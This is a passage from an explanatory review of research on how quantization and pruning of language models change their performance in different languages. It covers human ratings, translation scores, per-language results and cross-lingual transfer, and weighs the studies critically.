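These gains also explain most of an apparent benefit of 8-bit rounding. Marchisio and colleagues report that Command R improved by 1.3% on average after they rounded its weights and activations, but that average excludes mathematics, where the rounded model lost 5.5%. With mathematics included, the average gain was close to zero.

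Some other gains are probably noise. At 8 bits, the larger Aya model's average mathematics score outside English rose from 51.2% to 52.1%, but its German score fell by 7.2 points and its French score rose by 4.8. Such large, opposite swings in two similar languages are more likely to come from running a small test once than from a real effect of quantization.

### What did human raters notice?

According to the study, automatic tests badly understate the damage from quantization. With group-wise 4-bit rounding, Command R+ lost 1.7% in Japanese on automatic tests but 16.0% in human ratings. However, the two percentages measure different things, and the second is very uncertain.

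The raters were native-level speakers. For each of 150 difficult prompts, they saw an answer from the original model and one from the quantized model, in random order, and chose the better one. The team then converted the quantized model's win rate into a relative change:

relative change = (win rate − 50) / 50

Two equally good models should each win 50% of the time. The Japanese raters preferred the quantized model's answer 42% of the time, which gives (42 − 50) / 50 = −16%.

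The win rate measures how often an answer loses, not by how much, so this result doesn't mean that the answers were 16% worse. Suppose quantization made the answer slightly worse on 16% of the prompts and made no difference on the rest. If raters always noticed the worse answers and otherwise chose at random, the quantized model would win half of the remaining 84%, or 42%. It would also win 42% if the worse answers had become useless.

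A win rate of 42% on 150 prompts is 63 wins. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 50%, or a relative change between −32% and 0. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this far from 50% would happen about 6% of the time. The raters made 30 such comparisons across five languages, two sets of prompts and three levels of rounding, so one or two results like this could occur by chance.

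The team also used 150 easier prompts from a public collection called Dolly. The table shows how often raters preferred the 4-bit model's answer.

| Prompts | English | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 46.3% | 41.7% | 47.7% | 42.0% | 47.7% |
| Easier | 45.0% | 45.3% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 46.0% |

On the easier prompts, Japanese raters slightly preferred the quantized model. They also preferred the 8-bit model to the original on both sets of prompts, with win rates of 53.7% and 56.0%, which gives some idea of how much these figures can vary.

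Together, the ratings show some damage. The four languages other than English had an average win rate of 44.8% on the difficult prompts, with an interval of roughly 41% to 49%. But the ratings don't show that English suffered less. Over both sets of prompts, the average win rate was 45.7% in English and 46.4% in the other languages.

Most of the 1.7% loss comes from mathematics, where the Japanese score fell from 63.0% to 58.0%. On the other automatic tests, Japanese lost only 0.4%. Those tests mostly involve choosing an option or translating a sentence, so they could easily miss a decline in the quality of longer answers.

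Results from model judges were less consistent. GPT-4 and a reward model (a model trained to predict which answer people will prefer) compared the same pairs of answers. On the difficult Japanese prompts, GPT-4 chose the 4-bit model's answer 42.4% of the time, close to the human figure, but the reward model ranked neither model higher overall. On the easier Japanese prompts, both judges chose the 4-bit model's answer 42.3% of the time, while the human raters slightly favoured the 4-bit model.

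GPT-4 also judged the cruder version with one scale per column, which the human raters did not see. On the difficult prompts, that version won 34% of comparisons in French and Spanish and 40% in Japanese and Korean, so the Latin-alphabet languages lost more by this measure.

### Translation in 55 languages

Most of these tests use languages that Cohere's models officially support, and none goes below 4 bits. Marie and Fujita included more languages without official support and tested quantization below 4 bits. They used three Qwen3 models and two Llama models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, to translate news, fiction, speech and social media posts between English and 55 other languages and varieties.

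The study compared four methods at 4 bits: AWQ, GGUF, NF4 and AutoRound, which uses calibration text to learn whether to round each weight up or down. Only GGUF and AutoRound also had 2-bit versions. The detailed results are COMET translation scores for six languages.

At 4 bits, the two largest models rarely lost more than a point when translating from English, while the smallest lost up to 5.4 points. GGUF usually kept scores closest to the original model's. For example, when Qwen3-1.7B translated into Polish, its score fell from 64.7 to 64.2 with GGUF and to 60.1 with AWQ.

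The choice of model mattered at least as much. The next table shows how much two models of similar size lost when translating into English at 4 bits.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, from Bengali | Qwen3-8B, from Malayalam | Llama 3.1 8B, from Bengali | Llama 3.1 8B, from Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −0.6 | −0.6 | −4.0 | −9.3 |
| NF4 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −7.7 | −9.7 |
| GGUF | −0.2 | −0.1 | −4.2 | −3.0 |
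| AutoRound | −0.7 | −0.9 | −11.2 | −4.7 |

Qwen3 officially supports both languages and Llama 3.1 supports neither. Llama also started more than 10 points lower. In French, which both models support, neither lost more than 0.6 points with any method.

Marie and Fujita raised Llama 3.1 8B's temperature from 0 to 0.8, which makes its choice of words more random. This lowered the unquantized model's score for translation from Japanese by 1.3 points, from French by 0.5 and from Bengali by 1.5. In the same test, 4-bit GGUF quantization lowered the scores by 0.5, 0.2 and 4.9 points. Quantization therefore did less harm than the higher temperature for Japanese and French, but about three times as much for Bengali.

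At 2 bits, the gaps between languages became much wider. The table shows COMET scores for translation from English, before and after 2-bit GGUF quantization.

| Model | Japanese | French | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.4 → 69.4 | 74.2 → 66.2 | 64.7 → 48.2 | 50.1 → 30.8 | 35.9 → 23.7 | 27.3 → 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 → 83.7 | 80.8 → 79.2 | 78.6 → 72.5 | 76.1 → 59.9 | 57.9 → 40.6 | 42.0 → 37.7 |
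| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 → 72.7 | 77.7 → 73.4 | 78.0 → 66.8 | 75.6 → 46.2 | 57.9 → 39.3 | 45.5 → 35.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.1 → 86.0 | 81.7 → 80.5 | 81.8 → 78.1 | 80.0 → 74.7 | 65.4 → 56.1 | 54.9 → 44.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.6 → 84.2 | 81.0 → 79.8 | 82.9 → 81.0 | 80.9 → 78.9 | 67.6 → 63.2 | 67.5 → 58.7 |

Quantization lowered Qwen3-8B's COMET score by about 2 points for translation into Japanese and French, 16 into Bengali and 17 into Malayalam. These losses are very uneven, even allowing for COMET's limits across languages. Japanese lost about as little as French on this model, so a language doesn't need the Latin alphabet to avoid a large loss.

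AutoRound damaged the smaller models far more than GGUF did. With 2-bit AutoRound, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 47.0 for translation into Japanese and 63.9 for translation into French. On Llama 3.3 70B, the two methods' scores were within 2 points of each other for translation from every language into English, but not for translation from English into Bengali, Malayalam or Zulu.

The direction of translation made a large difference for the two 8-billion-weight models. With 2-bit GGUF, Qwen3-8B lost 16.2 points from English into Bengali but only 2.3 from Bengali into English. Llama 3.1 8B lost 29.4 and 2.0 points, respectively. Both models could apparently still read Bengali fairly well after losing much of their ability to write it. This interpretation calls for caution because the Bengali texts are themselves translations from English, and translations tend to be simpler than original writing.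 The pattern also did not hold for the smallest Qwen3 model, which lost about 19 points in both directions.

Two results run against the general trend. Qwen3-1.7B's Zulu score rose from 27.3 to 31.2 at 2 bits, but both scores are so low that probably neither version could translate into Zulu. The 2-bit GGUF version of Llama 3.1 8B also beat the 4-bit one at translating from Bengali, as mentioned earlier. Marie and Fujita ran each test only once and had no human raters, so these results remain unexplained. The language of the calibration text made little difference to most of their 4-bit scores.

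### Studies of single languages

Researchers who work on one language often test the models that its speakers might use. Most of these studies report small losses, but few repeat the test in English, so most can't show whether quantization reduces performance more in that language than in English.

Several such studies cover Arabic. *Compression Through a Context Lens* (2026) fine-tuned three models on Arabic legal material and then quantized them to NF4, a 4-bit format. When the models had no legal text to consult, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 0.2 points for Fanar and 1.6 for Jais, two models built for Arabic, and fell by 2.0 for the more general Qwen2.5-7B. FP4, a simpler 4-bit format, did worse than NF4 on all three models and lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.2 points. When the questions came with the relevant text, every quantized version scored at least 97%, which left little room to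 see differences.

Marie and Fujita tested whether a model built for Japanese resists quantization better in that language. They used a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had been trained on a further 200 billion Japanese tokens, and found no clear trend.

*Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) tested 11 models on ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions. Rounding to 8 bits, and in most cases to 4, lowered scores by less than 2 points. But the best unquantized model scored only 41.7%, and those with up to 7 billion weights mostly scored below 34%. Many of these smaller models did little better than guessing, so their scores could not fall much. *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025) avoids that problem by measuring written output. At 4 bits, its fine-tuned model needed 60% less memory, and its score on chrF++, a variant of chrF, fell from 37.71 to 37.37.

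For Urdu, *Alif* (2025) compared several GGUF versions of a model with 8 billion weights. Perplexity stayed about the same at 8 and 6 bits but was higher at 4, 3 and 2.

The most dramatic result for a single language is for Bengali, also called Bangla. Hossain, Shafin and Mumin (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of three models on five multiple-choice tests. Qwen2.5-7B's scores changed by at most 0.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.5 points on Bangla MMLU, which could be noise because the test has only 729 questions, and less than 1 point on each of the others. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B appeared to lose up to 57% of its accuracy.

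| Test | Guessing | GPT-OSS-20B | 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla MMLU | 25% | 36.9% | 23.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 44.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 58.4% | 26.8% |
| PIQA | 50% | 64.1% | 49.7% |
| BoolQ | 50% | 53.9% | 50.9% |

The 8-bit model scored about as well as guessing on every test. The original model was already close to guessing on BoolQ, so the small drop there is weak evidence for Hossain and colleagues' view that reading comprehension survives quantization.

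Rounding to 8 bits is unlikely to be the cause, because the two models also differ in training. The 8-bit model is a compressed version of Shining Valiant 3, not of OpenAI's original, according to its download page, groxaxo's *gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3-W8A16*. Valiant Labs, which made Shining Valiant 3, describes it as a reasoning fine-tune of GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of extra training and rounding.

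The model also may not have run properly. Hossain and colleagues call it a GGUF file and say they loaded it with llama.cpp, but its download page lists two other programs as compatible.

The baseline is also questionable. Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-20b*, another download page, states that the original model's evaluations used MXFP4, a 4-bit format, so the supposedly full-precision version may already have had rounded weights. Hossain and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effects of model, format and size. The study's Qwen and Llama results are more useful, and they agree with the small 8-bit losses in other languages.

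### Bits, model size and starting skill

The number of bits mainly predicts how much the losses can differ between languages. When Qwen3-8B was quantized with GGUF and translated from English into six languages, it lost 0.1 to 1.5 points at 4 bits and 1.6 to 17.3 points at 2 bits. Thomas found that at 3 bits, perplexity rose only slightly more in French and Spanish than in English, but much more in languages with non-Latin scripts.

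Mekala and colleagues found a similar threshold with their fact-finding test in 26 languages. At 8 bits, the average change was between −1.3 and +1.9 points for English, other well-resourced languages and low-resource languages. At 4 bits, the results depended on the method. English lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points, while the other well-resourced languages lost 3.8 with GPTQ and 14 with NF4. The low-resource languages (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil) lost 4.7 with AWQ and 8.4 with NF4. They did not consistently lose more than the well-resourced ones, and neither did languages with non-Latin scripts.

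Most of the NF4 result comes from Llama 3.1 70B, whose 59-point loss alone lowers the five-model average by about 12 points.

Larger models usually lose less. With group-wise 4-bit rounding, Command R+ lost 0.9% outside English and the smaller Command R lost 2.8%, and most of the 2-bit translation scores follow the same pattern. But the Llama models with 70 billion weights are a recurring exception. Marie and Fujita found that NF4 was competitive on models with 8 billion weights but the worst of the four 4-bit methods on Llama 3.3 70B, where it lowered the score for translation from Zulu into English by 6.2 points. Mekala and colleagues saw noticeable losses on Llama 3.1 70B even with 8-bit GPTQ, until they added SmoothQuant, which reduces the effect of outlier activations. These models are probably unusually hard to round, so their size helps little unless the method suits them.

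Starting skill is the least straightforward of the three. Marie and Fujita's figures only partly support their strong rule that the worse a model is in a language, the more it loses. Llama 3.1 8B started with similar COMET scores in French, Polish and Bengali (77.7, 78.0 and 75.6) but lost 4.3, 11.2 and 29.4 points at 2 bits. However, the model's skill may differ between languages even when its COMET scores are similar. Accuracy on a translated test is easier to compare.

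On Belebele, the smaller Aya model scored between 54% and 72% in 21 languages other than English before quantization. These starting scores account for only about 2% of the variation in how many points each language lost at 4 bits. Hindi had the lowest starting score and lost 4.5 points, while Chinese had the highest and lost 6.0. Korean lost 10.6 points and Indonesian 2.7, although both started in the 60s.

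A model's starting skill in a language predicts its loss better when the starting scores cover a wider range. In Zulu, the smallest Qwen3 model scored so low that it had almost no room to fall, while models that could translate somewhat better lost 4 to 11 points at 2 bits. In Bengali, the models that started at 50 to 76 lost 16 to 29 points, and the two that started at 80 or above lost only 5 and 2. Quantization therefore seems riskiest in languages that a model has learned partly but not well. Larger size can help by making the model better at a language, but only up to a point. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), which tested the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models, found that larger models lost less on average, but not in a way that made up for weakness in a language from the start.

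## Which languages does pruning harm, and which can it help?

The first broad test of pruning across languages, in 2022, had more hopeful results than the quantization experiments. A small multilingual model improved slightly in most languages, including some with very little training data, after losing half of its prunable weights. Later studies of large models pruned in one pass found losses, which were usually larger in languages other than English.

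### Recognising names in 40 languages

*Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues, 2022) studied multilingual BERT, a model with 177 million weights trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The team, which included all three researchers from the earlier study of pruned translation models, fine-tuned it to mark the names of people, places and organisations in sentences from the WikiAnn collection. WikiAnn has 20,000 training sentences in each of 24 languages, but only 100 each in Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba. The team fine-tuned one model on all 40 languages together and averaged the results of three runs.

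They measured performance with F1, which combines precision P (the share of marked names that are correct) with recall R (the share of real names that the model finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The software removed the smallest weights in several steps during fine-tuning. In the main version, it did not prune the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers for the first layer. The embeddings hold 91 million of the model's weights, so at "50% sparsity" the model lost half of the other 86 million, or about 24% of the total. Even at 98% sparsity, it kept more than half of its weights.

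The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for a few of the languages.

| Language | Training sentences | Dense | 50% sparse | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | 98% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 100 | 76.1 | 85.1 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Burmese | 100 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 52.7 | 36.2 |
| Yoruba | 100 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 79.6 | 62.6 |
| Swahili | 1,000 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
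| English | 20,000 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 69.5 |
| Thai | 20,000 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 42.9 |
| Average of all 40 | | 88.0 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 84.9 | 76.2 |

Ogueji and colleagues report that 26 of the 40 languages gained from moderate pruning, at 50% to 70% sparsity, including all three with only 100 training sentences. Their full results are slightly less favourable, with 23 languages improving at 50% sparsity and only 4 at 70%. Yoruba seems to be the 26th language, but it scored below the dense model at both levels and above it only at 90%.

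Most of the gains were also tiny. The average rose by 0.3 points at 50% sparsity, and Javanese accounted for about 70% of that rise. None of the 24 languages with 20,000 training sentences changed by more than about 0.8 points. Languages with less data did somewhat better. Seven of the nine with 5,000 sentences or fewer improved, compared with 16 of the other 31, but nine languages are too few to rule out chance.

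The scores for the smallest languages also vary erratically, which looks like noise. Javanese gained 9 points at 50% sparsity, but that gain was gone at 70%. When the team pruned the embeddings too, Javanese fell slightly at 50% and gained 7 points at 70%. If pruning helped Javanese, the benefit would probably vary less between settings.

The losses at high sparsity are much clearer. At 98% sparsity, the average score fell by 13% in relative terms, and the three languages with 100 training sentences lost an average of 24%. The amount of fine-tuning data doesn't fully explain the losses. Swahili had 1,000 sentences and lost 7%, while English had 20,000 and lost 18%. Thai also had 20,000 and lost 47%, more than any other language. Burmese, Japanese and Chinese had the next largest losses. All four languages are normally written without spaces between words, which may make it harder to find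 where a name begins and ends.

A language's score before pruning seems to be a better guide to how much pruning harms it. Ogueji and colleagues grouped the languages by script and by family, and in both cases the groups with the lowest starting scores lost the most at extreme sparsity. English fits this pattern, since its starting score was below the average for the 40 languages.

The labels are another reason to ignore small differences. A program produced them from Wikipedia, and some are wrong. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of randomness in training but not the effect of these errors, because every run used the same training and test labels. Ogueji and colleagues warn that cleaner, human-labelled data might give different results.

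### Swapping the names

The team also tested the models on sentences in which they had replaced each name with another of the same kind. "It is found in Peru", for example, became "It is found in Carbon Cliff, Illinois". The table shows F1 scores averaged over the 40 languages.

| Version | Ordinary sentences | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 88.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% sparse, embeddings kept whole | 88.3 | 72.9 |
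| 98% sparse, embeddings kept whole | 76.2 | 62.7 |
| 50% sparse, embeddings also pruned | 88.1 | 0.5 |
| 98% sparse, embeddings also pruned | 71.1 | 3.8 |

The dense model failed almost completely, while the version with half of its non-embedding weights pruned kept most of its accuracy. Pruning the embeddings as well removed the whole benefit, although it hardly affected the score on ordinary sentences at 50% sparsity. The pattern was the same when the new names came from other languages in the same script or language family.

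Ogueji and colleagues suggest that the dense model had overfitted to typical names and their usual contexts. Ahia and colleagues explained their translation models' results similarly, saying that pruning left less room for memorised details. But it is hard to see why overfitting would make the dense model miss almost all of the swapped names in every one of the 40 languages. It found most names in ordinary test sentences, and some of those names must have been new to it.

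Until somebody repeats the experiment, this jump is weak evidence that pruning makes multilingual models more robust, because an error in how the team ran the test could produce such an abrupt pattern. Random variation in training is not the cause, since ten models that the team fine-tuned on one language each showed the same jump, from 1.9 to 68.6 on average. Wrong labels do more damage in swapped sentences, where they can put a name in the wrong place, but they can't explain the jump because they affect the dense and pruned models alike.

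### Learning languages together or separately

On ordinary sentences in the same ten languages, the jointly trained model did better than the single-language models before pruning, and its lead grew with sparsity.

| Training | Dense | 50% sparse | 90% sparse | 98% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 languages together | 84.9 | 85.9 | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| One language at a time | 82.2 | 80.6 | 66.8 | 56.0 |

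At 90% sparsity, the joint model had lost 2 points, while the single-language models had lost 15. A heavily pruned model apparently still benefits from what it learned in other languages, and may depend on that knowledge more.

Any real benefit of moderate pruning for Javanese and Yoruba probably came from sharing a model with other languages. If pruning helped by preventing the model from memorising a small training set, the single-language models for these two should have gained the most, because each had only 100 training sentences. But at 50% sparsity, Javanese had already fallen from 54.8 to 50.4 and Yoruba from 72.1 to 62.7.

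In *Probing Structured Pruning on Multilingual Pre-trained Models*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested structured pruning on nine tasks and found that choosing separately for each language which parts of the model to remove did not improve results.

### Large models pruned in one pass

Multilingual BERT could adjust to each round of pruning because fine-tuning continued throughout, but a large language model pruned in one shot can't adjust this way. In *M-Wanda*, Choenni and Titov (2025) measured the effect of one-shot pruning on 15 languages before proposing their own multilingual version of Wanda. They applied standard Wanda to six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, including three sizes of Llama 3, at sparsities from 35% to 60%. They calibrated with 16 passages in English and 8 in each of the other languages, so a lack of calibration text in those languages can't explain the losses.

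In all three Llama models, perplexity rose substantially in every language as sparsity increased from 45% to 50%. It rose most in under-represented languages, which were mostly outside the Indo-European family. English perplexity did not rise like this when the team calibrated only on English, the usual setting for Wanda. A developer who tested only English could therefore easily choose 50% sparsity, the most common choice, and miss the damage in other languages.

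At 50% sparsity, the average perplexity of Llama 3 8B over the 15 languages was 19.6, up from 11.4. Accuracy on six kinds of task, averaged over languages, fell clearly between 40% and 50% sparsity. The 8-billion-weight model pruned by half did no better than the dense 3-billion-weight model, and the pruned 3-billion-weight model did no better than the dense 1-billion-weight model, even though the pruned model had more weights left in both cases. For multilingual use, a small dense model is therefore a better choice than a larger one pruned to this sparsity, especially since the dense model runs fast on any hardware.

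The scores for individual languages are harder to interpret because Choenni and Titov don't give the dense model's score for each language. On XNLI, a multilingual version of the MNLI inference task, the pruned 8-billion-weight model scored 55.4% in English and 32.8% in Arabic, where guessing would give about 33%. Pruning may not have caused the low Arabic score, since the dense model may have scored just as low.

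Their results do show that English perplexity is a poor guide to which pruning method works best across languages. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity left Llama 3 8B with reasonable perplexity in English but raised the 15-language average to 403. A newer method called RIA, which compares each weight with the others on the same input and output channels, had slightly lower perplexity than Wanda in English (25.05 versus 25.16) but a higher average over all 15 languages (20.45 versus 19.59). It was also worse than Wanda on four of the other five models. When Choenni and Titov repeated Wanda with three different calibration samples, the average varied by only about 0.3, so the difference between the two methods' averages is probably real.

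### How much worse than English?

Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, give figures for each of seven languages. They pruned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity five times to measure variation in the results. The table shows perplexity on web text when the calibration text was in English. The last column gives the squared distance between the outputs of the model's layers before and after pruning with Wanda, scaled so that English is 1.

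| Language | Dense perplexity | After Wanda | Wanda ratio | SparseGPT ratio | Change in layer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 12.9 | 21.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| German | 10.7 | 19.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| Russian | 9.2 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.12 |
| Chinese | 14.2 | 35.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| Arabic | 13.7 | 44.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.32 |
| Swahili | 11.6 | 42.1 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.54 |

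Pruning harmed Spanish barely more than English, but Wanda more than tripled perplexity in Arabic and Swahili. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so the alphabet can't be the main cause of its loss. A lack of training text is a more plausible cause, since Meta does not list Swahili among the languages in Llama 3's training data. English calibration text explains only part of the loss, because Wanda still raised Swahili perplexity to about 2.5 times its level before pruning when the calibration text was in Swahili.

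Chinese is the exception in the last column. Its layer outputs changed no more than those of English, yet its perplexity rose much more. Keeping layer outputs close to the original therefore isn't enough to preserve performance in every language.

Pruning does more damage when the model has to write answers. In a 2024 version of their study, Kurz and colleagues also tested the pruned model on free-answer questions, again with English calibration text. They scored the answers using F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one.

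| Language | Dense F1 | 50% sparse F1 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.3 | 19.4 | −18.9 | −49% |
| German | 26.8 | 6.3 | −20.5 | −76% |
| Arabic | 8.9 | 0.2 | −8.7 | −98% |

Arabic lost the fewest points, but only because it started with fewer than 9. Relative change is the fairer measure because guessing earns almost nothing on free-answer questions, and by that measure the pruned model lost practically all its ability to answer in Arabic. German is the most convincing case of uneven damage because it started lower than English and still lost more points, so its loss was larger in both absolute and relative terms.

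Perplexity gave little warning of this gap, since with Wanda it rose only slightly more in German than in English.

### A score that rose after pruning

In one exception from the 2024 version of the study, pruning raised Llama 3 8B's Chinese score on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test. Pruning probably did not improve the model's reading of Chinese, since Chinese perplexity more than doubled with both Wanda and SparseGPT.

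More likely, the dense model's score understated its comprehension. A model can understand a passage and still lose marks, for example by choosing one answer letter too often or replying in a format that the scoring program can't read. Pruning could reduce such errors and raise the score without improving comprehension. Strict formatting rules similarly understated the dense Qwen model's ability in Rasymas and Kvedaras's marketing-email task.

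If the Chinese baseline is too low, others may be too. The dense model's Arabic score of 8.9 on free answers could be low partly because the model worded its answers differently from the expected ones or replied in English. The 98% relative loss would then measure the drop in matching answers more accurately than the drop in knowledge. Researchers could check by reading a sample of the dense model's answers and testing it with a second prompt before pruning.

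### Exceptions to the pattern

The languages that lose most are not always the ones with the least data. Wen and colleagues found a large loss in Swahili, but Russian also lost 14.0 points on open questions when the passages were shortened, more than Bengali (10.0) or Telugu (5.5). Telugu probably lost little because the dense model already did poorly in it. Even with a worked example in the prompt, that model answered only 24.5% of the Telugu questions correctly, compared with 56.0% in Russian.

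In Russian, the worked example cut the gap between the dense and pruned models from 14.0 to 3.5 points. Wen and colleagues' prompts gave the instructions in English for every language, with only the passages and questions in the language being tested. The example may therefore have helped partly by showing the pruned model what kind of answer to give and in which language.

Pruning also doesn't always hurt other languages more than English. When Rasymas and Kvedaras removed experts from models, the damage was clearly greater in other languages on only one task, even though at least 68% of the calibration text was in English. One of their models did start answering in the wrong language, which they consider clearer evidence of damage outside English than the results on the task with untranslated opening words.

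### Why the early gains did not carry over

The 2022 gains and the later losses came from experiments that differ in at least three ways, and nobody has tested each difference separately.

Retraining is probably the most important difference. Ogueji and colleagues found that magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity left multilingual BERT's average score unharmed, but in one of Choenni and Titov's comparisons, the same method and sparsity made Llama 3 8B almost useless outside English. BERT had plenty of time to recover, because its fine-tuning lasted for 60 passes through the training data and, according to the published settings, pruning ended within the first five. It also trained on labelled examples from every language in the test, so the remaining weights could partly compensate for the lost ones in each language. One-shot methods adjust the remaining weights far less, or not at all.

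Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, but some methods need less. In *Multilingual Iterative Model Pruning*, Wibowo, Song and colleagues remove layers from models with 7 and 8 billion weights in several rounds, then repair the damage by training a small set of added weights so that the pruned model imitates the original.

The effect of pruning also depends on the task. To recognise names, the model only sorts each word into one of a few categories, and a mistake on one word doesn't change the text it reads next. When it writes a free answer, it reads its own earlier words, so mistakes can accumulate. The gap between multiple-choice and open answers in Wen and colleagues' study suggests that the task makes a large difference even for a single pruned model.

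Size is the least convincing of the three explanations. In English, larger models usually tolerate one-shot pruning better than smaller ones, as Sun and colleagues found with Wanda, so a model 45 times the size of multilingual BERT might be expected to lose less. But a name recogniser may be able to spare many weights that a large model uses for general knowledge and fluent writing.

The sparsity figures are not quite comparable either. The embeddings, which are left unpruned, made up about half of multilingual BERT but are a much smaller share of an 8-billion-weight model, so 50% sparsity removes a larger share of the bigger model's weights. A fairer test would prune one large model to 50% with the same method, then measure how well it recognizes names and writes free answers in the same languages before and after retraining. That would show how much of the damage comes from losing the weights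 and how much from not retraining those that remain.

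## Does ability still carry over from one language to another after compression?

A compressed model may score lower in Swahili because it understands Swahili less well (a language loss) or because it understands the question but no longer applies what it learned in English (a transfer loss). Ordinary test scores don't separate the two, and they also fall when the model makes errors of form, such as answering in the wrong language.

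To separate the two losses, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on English examples of a task and another copy on Swahili examples. They would compress both copies in the same way, then test them in Swahili against their dense versions. The copy trained in Swahili has little need for transfer, so its loss mainly measures damage to its Swahili and to the model in general. That gives

transfer loss = loss after English training − loss after Swahili training

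For example, compression might lower the English-trained copy's score from 70% to 62% and the Swahili-trained copy's score from 74% to 71%. The losses are 8 and 3 points, so about 5 of the English-trained copy's 8 points are transfer loss. The subtraction works only if all four scores are well above chance.

Very few studies have tested anything like this. The closest are three 2022 studies of pruning in XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on text in 100 languages. No similar study appears to exist for quantization or for a model with billions of weights.

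### Models fine-tuned only in English

Two of the three studies ran only the English half of the design. *TextPruner* (2022), which presents a pruning toolkit, fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples from XNLI, a multilingual inference task, used English text to decide what to prune, and tested the model in English and Chinese. It concluded that the neurons that handle meaning serve many languages, but results from one language besides English are weak evidence for that. *Aligned Weight Regularizers for Pruning Pretrained Neural Networks* (2022) covers more tasks and languages. It also trained its models only on English data, pruning 10% of their weights after every 15 training passes, and expected them to tolerate less pruning than models tested only in English.

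Li and colleagues removed half of XLM-R's weights outside the embeddings, then trained the model further on text in 100 languages to repair some of the damage. They fine-tuned it either on English examples alone or on mostly machine-translated examples in all the test languages. The table shows how many points the model lost in each case with their best pruning method, averaged over the test languages.

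| Task | Loss after English-only training | Loss after training in all languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, inference | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| PAWS-X, recognising paraphrases | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Parts of speech | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Names | 4.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| XQuAD, questions about a passage | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| MLQA, questions about a passage | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| TyDiQA, questions about a passage | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

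On average, pruning lowered scores by 3.7 points when the model depended on transfer and by 1.6 when it did not. This is the best available evidence that pruning weakens transfer as well as the model's ability in individual languages. However, training in all languages also gave the model several times as many examples, and the extra data may have helped it recover. The averages also include English, which needs no transfer, so they may understate the gap for the other languages.

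Li and colleagues also tested whether the model could match sentences with their translations. Accuracy on one set fell from 53.4% to 40.5%, and the F1 score on another fell from 63.3 to 46.6, the largest losses in the experiment. When the team chose what to prune separately for each language, the scores fell only to 48.6% and 57.5, but XNLI accuracy after English-only training was lower (68.6% instead of 70.4%). So a model can be better at matching translations without being better at carrying a task from one language to another.

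### Do languages share the weights that matter?

Ability should still transfer between languages after pruning if the weights that matter for English also matter for other languages. Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this on multilingual BERT. They fine-tuned the model on a task in one language, removed the 10% of weights with the smallest values, reset the rest to their pretrained values, and repeated the process for five rounds, leaving half the weights. They then retrained this sub-network on the same task in another language and compared it with a sub-network chosen using that second language.

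On XNLI, the language of the data used to choose the sub-network hardly mattered. The sub-network chosen with English data scored 71.2% after retraining in Arabic, compared with 70.3% for the one chosen with Arabic data and 61.5% for a random half of the weights. In Swahili, the three scores were 66.4%, 66.1% and 59.6%. The language mattered more for recognising names. In Chinese, the English sub-network had an F1 score of 76.9, compared with 79.3 for the Chinese one.

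The team also measured the overlap between two sub-networks as the number of weights both kept divided by the number at least one kept. Two random halves share a quarter of all weights and together cover three quarters, so their overlap is a third. The name-recognition sub-networks overlapped the most, but they carried over less well than those for XNLI. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that the few weights they did not share hold knowledge about people and places discussed mainly in one language.

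At 80% sparsity, the sub-networks transferred much less well on both tasks. The team thinks heavy pruning removes the weights that languages share and keeps those specific to the language and task used for pruning. If so, transfer loss should grow with sparsity. But the experiment does not measure transfer loss directly, because the team retrained every sub-network on labelled examples in the second language.

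*Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021) studies transfer from English to 35 target languages. It changes only a small share of the model's weights during fine-tuning, but the model stays at full size. Foroutan and colleagues used its method of ranking weights to prune half of multilingual BERT, and performance fell by about 5% on XNLI and 6% on named-entity recognition.

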